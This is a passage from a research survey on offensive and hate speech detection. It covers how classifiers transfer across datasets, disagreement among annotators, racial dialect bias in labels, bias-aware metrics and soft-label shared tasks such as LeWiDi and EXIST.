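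The evidence favouring published lists over BERT is limited. Schouten and colleagues tried four lists, and two did worse than BERT on HateXplain. The extended list beat BERT there by only about two points, and BERT was the only language model in the comparison. Some of the drop in scores also reflects differences in annotation rather than worse detection. HateXplain's annotators highlighted far more words per post than the 2021 raters did, so a tagger that has learned to follow one group's annotations loses points on the other's even if it recognises every insult. The researchers considered the gold answer doubtful in 41% of the HateXplain errors they examined.

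However, the error analysis found that BERT had missed an openly toxic word in 32% of its sampled errors on the 2021 test, compared with 2% for the published list. BERT also sometimes marked the target as toxic, such as "republican" in a comment telling Republicans they weren't welcome.

These tests used only posts already known to be toxic. In practice, a classifier has to identify the toxic posts first, and it may also have been trained on data from another domain. When a classifier trained on HateXplain screened the posts first, the published list's score on the toxic posts of the 2021 test fell from 0.461 to 0.234. The list had not changed, so the classifier must have been rejecting most of the toxic posts. With a classifier trained on comments from the same site, the list scored 0.467. The two-step design that the competition's organisers recommended therefore works only as well as its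 classifier does on the new site.

### Do large language models narrow the gap?

Larger models' scores seem to drop less on new data, especially after training on hate speech. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested embeddings from large language models on implied hate, the kind that transferred worst in Wiegand and colleagues' study. Fine-tuning these models improved on earlier results by up to 20.35 points across datasets, but by only up to 1.1 points within a dataset. Bigger models also did better across datasets.

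How a system is trained also matters. The largest gains came from NV-Embed, a model that turns texts into embeddings. Leaving it unchanged and training only a small classifier on its output lowered the score by less than two points within a dataset but by up to seven across datasets. Prompted language models did less well, which the paper attributes partly to safety training that affects how they handle hateful text and partly to their not being designed as classifiers.

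Combining datasets works better than it did in 2019, at least for a model that can follow instructions. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a language model trained on many hate speech datasets, with each task written as an instruction. It matched and often beat the best BERT-style systems, and it could also handle tasks outside its training. The improvement may come from the instructions, which can specify whose definition of "offensive" applies to a given post. Ruiter and colleagues' BERT did not have that information.

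Another approach is to replace collected posts with synthetic ones. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) generates training posts from descriptions of personas. A DeBERTa model trained on them had an F1 of 0.709 on HateXplain and 0.898 on HateBenchSet, two of the paper's four benchmarks. The paper calls the results across the four "relatively stable", which is too generous given the 19-point difference between these two. But the difference doesn't measure transfer, because HateXplain, whose three annotators often disagreed, may be harder. A better comparison is with a model trained on each benchmark's own posts. BERT trained on HateXplain's posts reached 0.687 in 2020, though on three classes instead of two. The 0.709 is therefore respectable for a model trained on synthetic posts, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

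Transfer between languages adds a difficulty, because what people regard as hateful varies between countries as well as websites. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) extends the design of Wiegand and colleagues from six datasets to 14 languages, training a classifier on each language and testing it on all the others. A low score can mean that the classifier can't process the test language well, or that annotators for the two languages would have labelled the same post differently.

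## Whose judgement do the correct answers record?

Annotators who share a language also disagree about the same post. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the tweet "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist", which three of five crowd workers called offensive. Its gold label is therefore "offensive", the same as if all five had agreed.

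A majority vote discards how close the vote was and who voted which way. A system that labels this tweet harmless gets no credit, although two of the five workers would agree with it. The gold label also depends partly on who was asked. If 60% of all possible annotators would find the tweet offensive, a new panel of five would still label it harmless about 32% of the time.

### Error or information?

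One view is that annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes. They get tired or misunderstand the rules, and clearer guidelines and better training should help them agree. The sexism task EDOS supports this view, since its trained annotators were right far more often than crowd workers. Some researchers have gone further and suggested removing disputed posts from the training data or choosing their labels by coin toss.

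The other view is that disagreement shows how people differ. The best evidence for it in the 2023 report comes from 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labelled every tweet for hate speech. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the Muslim annotators saw hate and the others did not, whereas careless mistakes would have gone both ways. The organisers chose the gold label for tweets with a three-three split at random, because there was no majority.

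Each view can be right about some posts, but other disagreements arise because context is missing. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) read through their most disputed tweets and found many that needed more context. For example, nobody can tell from "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" whom the writer means or how serious they are. Showing annotators the earlier tweets might help in such cases, but better guidelines wouldn't.

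### How agreement affects training and test scores

For the same study, five American crowd workers labelled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. The researchers deliberately included many tweets on which five BERT classifiers disagreed. They also excluded workers who did badly on tweets with an obvious answer. Even so, the workers were unanimous on only 42% of the tweets, and split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%.

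The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on tweets from each level of agreement, with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive ones.

| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| Four to one | 900 | 0.734 |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Three to two, with random labels | 900 | 0.505 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 |

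Adding the most disputed tweets to the training data lowered the score by a point, which is a reason to leave them out. But their majority labels were much better than random ones, so those labels still carry useful information.

Agreement mattered even more in the test data. The best of these models scored 0.860 on unanimous tweets, 0.768 on four-to-one tweets and 0.574 on three-to-two tweets. Guessing would score about 0.5. Some of the model's errors probably reflect the choice of annotators, since another panel would have labelled many of the three-to-two tweets differently.

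Leonardelli and colleagues also had five workers relabel 1,173 tweets from the English test of OffensEval 2020. The workers were unanimous on 76% of the tweets and split three to two on only 10%. Systems from the competition averaged 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on those split three to two. The researchers conclude that the large number of clear cases most probably explains the competition's high scores, which fits the other evidence that the 2020 test was easy.

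They add that so few disputes may be natural on Twitter, because they estimate that 69% of the 400,000 tweets they had collected would get a unanimous label. This comparison makes the OffensEval test look slightly more typical than it is, because the test has a larger share of offensive tweets, which get unanimous labels less often. Workers were unanimous on 45% of the test's offensive tweets and 86% of its inoffensive ones, compared with estimates of 30% and 74% for the larger collection. The OffensEval instructions may explain part of the gap, because they count any profanity as offensive, which leaves less room for disagreement.

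### Tweets in African American English

Annotators can also agree and be wrong if they all misread a post in the same way. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In this dialect, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Jigsaw's toxicity detector, Perspective, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

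The researchers took two widely used datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In both, tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its mistakes on the two dialects.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
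|---|---|---|
| First dataset: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First dataset: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second dataset: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second dataset: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was *more* accurate on African American English, probably because annotators had called most of those tweets offensive. A competition that ranked systems by accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The error rates may also be too low, because they are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If annotators mislabelled a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier flags it, that doesn't count as a mistake.

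On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier labelled 39% of the tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 19% of those in white-aligned English. This is evidence of bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally offensive on average, which the researchers assume.

An experiment gave more direct evidence that the labels depend on what annotators know. Crowd workers judged 1,351 tweets. Some were first told the tweet's likely dialect or asked to think about the likely race of its author. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

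| What workers were told | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The wording of the question made at least as much difference as the extra information, so a dataset's creators can change many gold labels without changing the tweets. Sap and colleagues caution that 75% of the workers were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The result partly supports the first view of disagreement, since better instructions changed the answers. Collecting more votes under the old instructions would only have made the same misreading look more certain.

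In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Training can also reduce the bias. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of African American English. It wrongly flagged far fewer tweets in that dialect and was almost as good at finding hate speech.

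### The Jigsaw competition on unintended bias

In 2019 Jigsaw made a related kind of bias part of the ranking score in a Kaggle contest, Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification. The contest used the Civil Comments data and attracted more than 3,000 teams, according to Jigsaw's slides on Data Council's website.

In the data that Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) used in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators said so. They report that about 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with about 20% of those mentioning Black people and 19% of those mentioning gay people. A classifier can therefore reduce its errors on such data by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

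The score was built from AUC, which shows how reliably a system rates toxic comments above harmless ones. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, describe three versions for each group:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
- **BPSN AUC** compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. It falls if a system rates "I am a gay person, ask me anything" as more toxic than "What the heck is wrong with you?"
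- **BNSP AUC** compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. It falls if a system underrates attacks on the group.

(The letters stand for "background positive, subgroup negative" and the reverse, where "positive" means toxic.) The scoring code in MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle contests, combines them as follows:

final score = 1/4 × AUC on all comments + 1/4 × average subgroup AUC + 1/4 × average BPSN AUC + 1/4 × average BNSP AUC

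Each average covers nine groups: men, women, gay people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people and people with a mental illness. It is a power mean, which raises each AUC to the power −5, averages the results, and raises that average to the power −1/5. This gives extra weight to the group where a system does worst. If a system has an AUC of 0.95 for eight groups and 0.75 for the ninth, the ordinary average is 0.928 but the power mean is 0.908.

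Three quarters of the score thus depended on comments that mention these groups, so a team couldn't win by ignoring them. But the method assumes the labels are reliable, a limit that Borkan and colleagues acknowledge. If annotators misjudge harmless comments about a group, a system that copies their mistakes still gets full marks. The score also covers only the groups a comment mentions, not its author's dialect, so it could have missed the bias Sap and colleagues found.

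### Soft labels and cross-entropy

Organisers can also change the gold answer itself. A *soft label* records the share of annotators who chose each answer. For the tweet about German tourists it is 0.6 offensive and 0.4 inoffensive. A system also outputs two probabilities, and *cross-entropy* measures how well they fit the votes:

cross-entropy = −(0.6 × ln of the probability for "offensive" + 0.4 × ln of the probability for "inoffensive")

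Lower scores are better. The table compares three systems on this tweet. The last column gives a simpler measure, Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares.

| Predicted probability of "offensive" | Majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.40 |

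The third system gets the majority label wrong but describes the annotators' labels better than the first. The perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.67 here but would have 0 on a unanimous tweet, so cross-entropy scores on two datasets are comparable only if the annotators disagreed at similar rates.

### Learning with Disagreements

SemEval's Learning with Disagreements tasks rank systems in this way. The first, in 2021, had no offensive-language data. More than 100 research groups downloaded its six datasets, but very few submitted results. The 2023 edition was entirely about abusive language, and 30 teams took part.

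| Dataset | Posts | Unanimous | Best cross-entropy | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets about Brexit | 1,120 | 69% | 0.235 | 0.933 |
| Sexism in Arabic tweets | 943 | 65% | 0.469 | 0.848 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 4,050 | 86% | 0.185 | 0.944 |
| Offensive tweets (from *Agreeing to Disagree*) | 10,753 | 42% | 0.472 | 0.847 |

The 0.472 in the last row is better than it looks. Judging by how the votes were split in the whole dataset, a system that gave every tweet the same 34% chance of being offensive would score about 0.64, and a perfect system would score about 0.34. The best systems got a little over half of the way from the first score to the second.

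UMUTeam's system had an F1 of 0.81 on these tweets but a cross-entropy of 0.73, worse than the constant guess. The team had not used the disagreements in training. Such a system usually picks the majority label but gives it far too high a probability. Overall, though, the rankings by F1 and cross-entropy were fairly similar.

The two measures differed most on disputed posts. On the posts that divided annotators most evenly, the leading systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time. The organisers had settled ties at random, so some of these errors are not evidence of how well the systems worked.

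The competition provides less evidence about how to build a good system. The top two teams trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst, and none of the seven best teams wrote a paper.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, whose datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference but not offensive language. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with distance measures such as Manhattan distance because cross-entropy can give counterintuitive results. For instance, one very confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions. They also added a second task, predicting how each annotator will answer. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped a great deal, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference.

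### EXIST

EXIST, a yearly competition on sexism in English and Spanish, began in 2021 and has scored systems against the spread of annotators' votes since 2023. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, explain that teams can submit yes/no answers, probabilities or both. The yes/no ranking includes only tweets with more than three votes for one answer, so the most disputed tweets count only in the soft ranking, which uses the spread of votes.

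That ranking uses a measure called ICM-Soft, which compares predicted and actual vote shares and gives more weight to unusual levels of agreement. For the finer labels, it also penalises confusing sexist posts with harmless ones more than confusing two kinds of sexism. A perfect system has a normalised score of 1. In 2025, the best of 65 soft submissions on whether a tweet was sexist scored 0.67, and the average was 0.49.

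For comparison, *SafeSpeech* (2025) reports that the best yes/no system on the English tweets in 2024 had a normalised ICM of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.76. The gap suggests that predicting the annotators' votes is harder than predicting the majority label, but the measures differ and the soft ranking includes Spanish.

Most teams still prefer the older yes/no format. On that task in 2025, 87 teams submitted yes/no answers and 30 submitted probabilities. The 2026 edition turned to memes and short videos and, according to CLEF's *EXIST* page, added heart-rate, eye-tracking and brain-activity data from people who saw potentially sexist content. These data can show that someone reacted but may not show why, since both jokes and insults can raise a person's pulse.

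### Scoring spans against each rater

The data from the 2021 toxic spans competition include every rater's highlights, so researchers could score systems against individual raters instead of the majority. The table shows such scores for "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." in the same hypothetical case as before, where one rater marked "despicable", another "trash" and a third nothing, which leaves the gold answer empty.

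| System marks | Official score | Average F1 against the three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.33 |
| "trash" | 0 | 0.33 |
| "despicable" and "trash" | 0 | 0.43 |

The system that finds both insults comes first when systems are scored against each rater. Scoring this way could affect the ranking a lot, because the leading systems lost many points on posts like this one.

The method also has drawbacks. No system could score 1 on a post where the raters disagreed, and the highest possible score would vary from post to post. A rater who overlooked a word would count as much as one who considered it harmless. A compromise would be to give each character a soft label equal to the share of raters who marked it.

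### A moderator has to decide yes or no

One objection is that a moderator must either remove a tweet or keep it, even if only three fifths of annotators would remove it. Moderators also follow their site's guidelines rather than their own feelings, as Schouten and colleagues note, citing earlier research. If the guidelines clearly forbid a post, annotators who would allow it have made a mistake, and a system shouldn't learn to reproduce it.

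But only the final decision has to be yes or no. Classifiers usually produce a score, and a site can choose what to do at each level. It might automatically remove posts that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.4 and 0.9 to a moderator. The tweet about German tourists belongs in the second group, but majority labels reward a system for pushing the tweet's score towards 1. Soft labels reward it for keeping the score near 0.6.

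This is a good argument for using soft labels to decide which posts a person should review, but a weaker one for using them to decide what that person should then do. If three Muslim annotators call a tweet hateful and three others don't, the soft label is 0.5, which, like a majority vote, doesn't show who objected. A site that wants to give more weight to the targeted group's judgement needs the individual answers. Systems that predict each annotator's answers might eventually supply them, but the 2025 competition tested such systems only on people whose earlier answers were in the training data.
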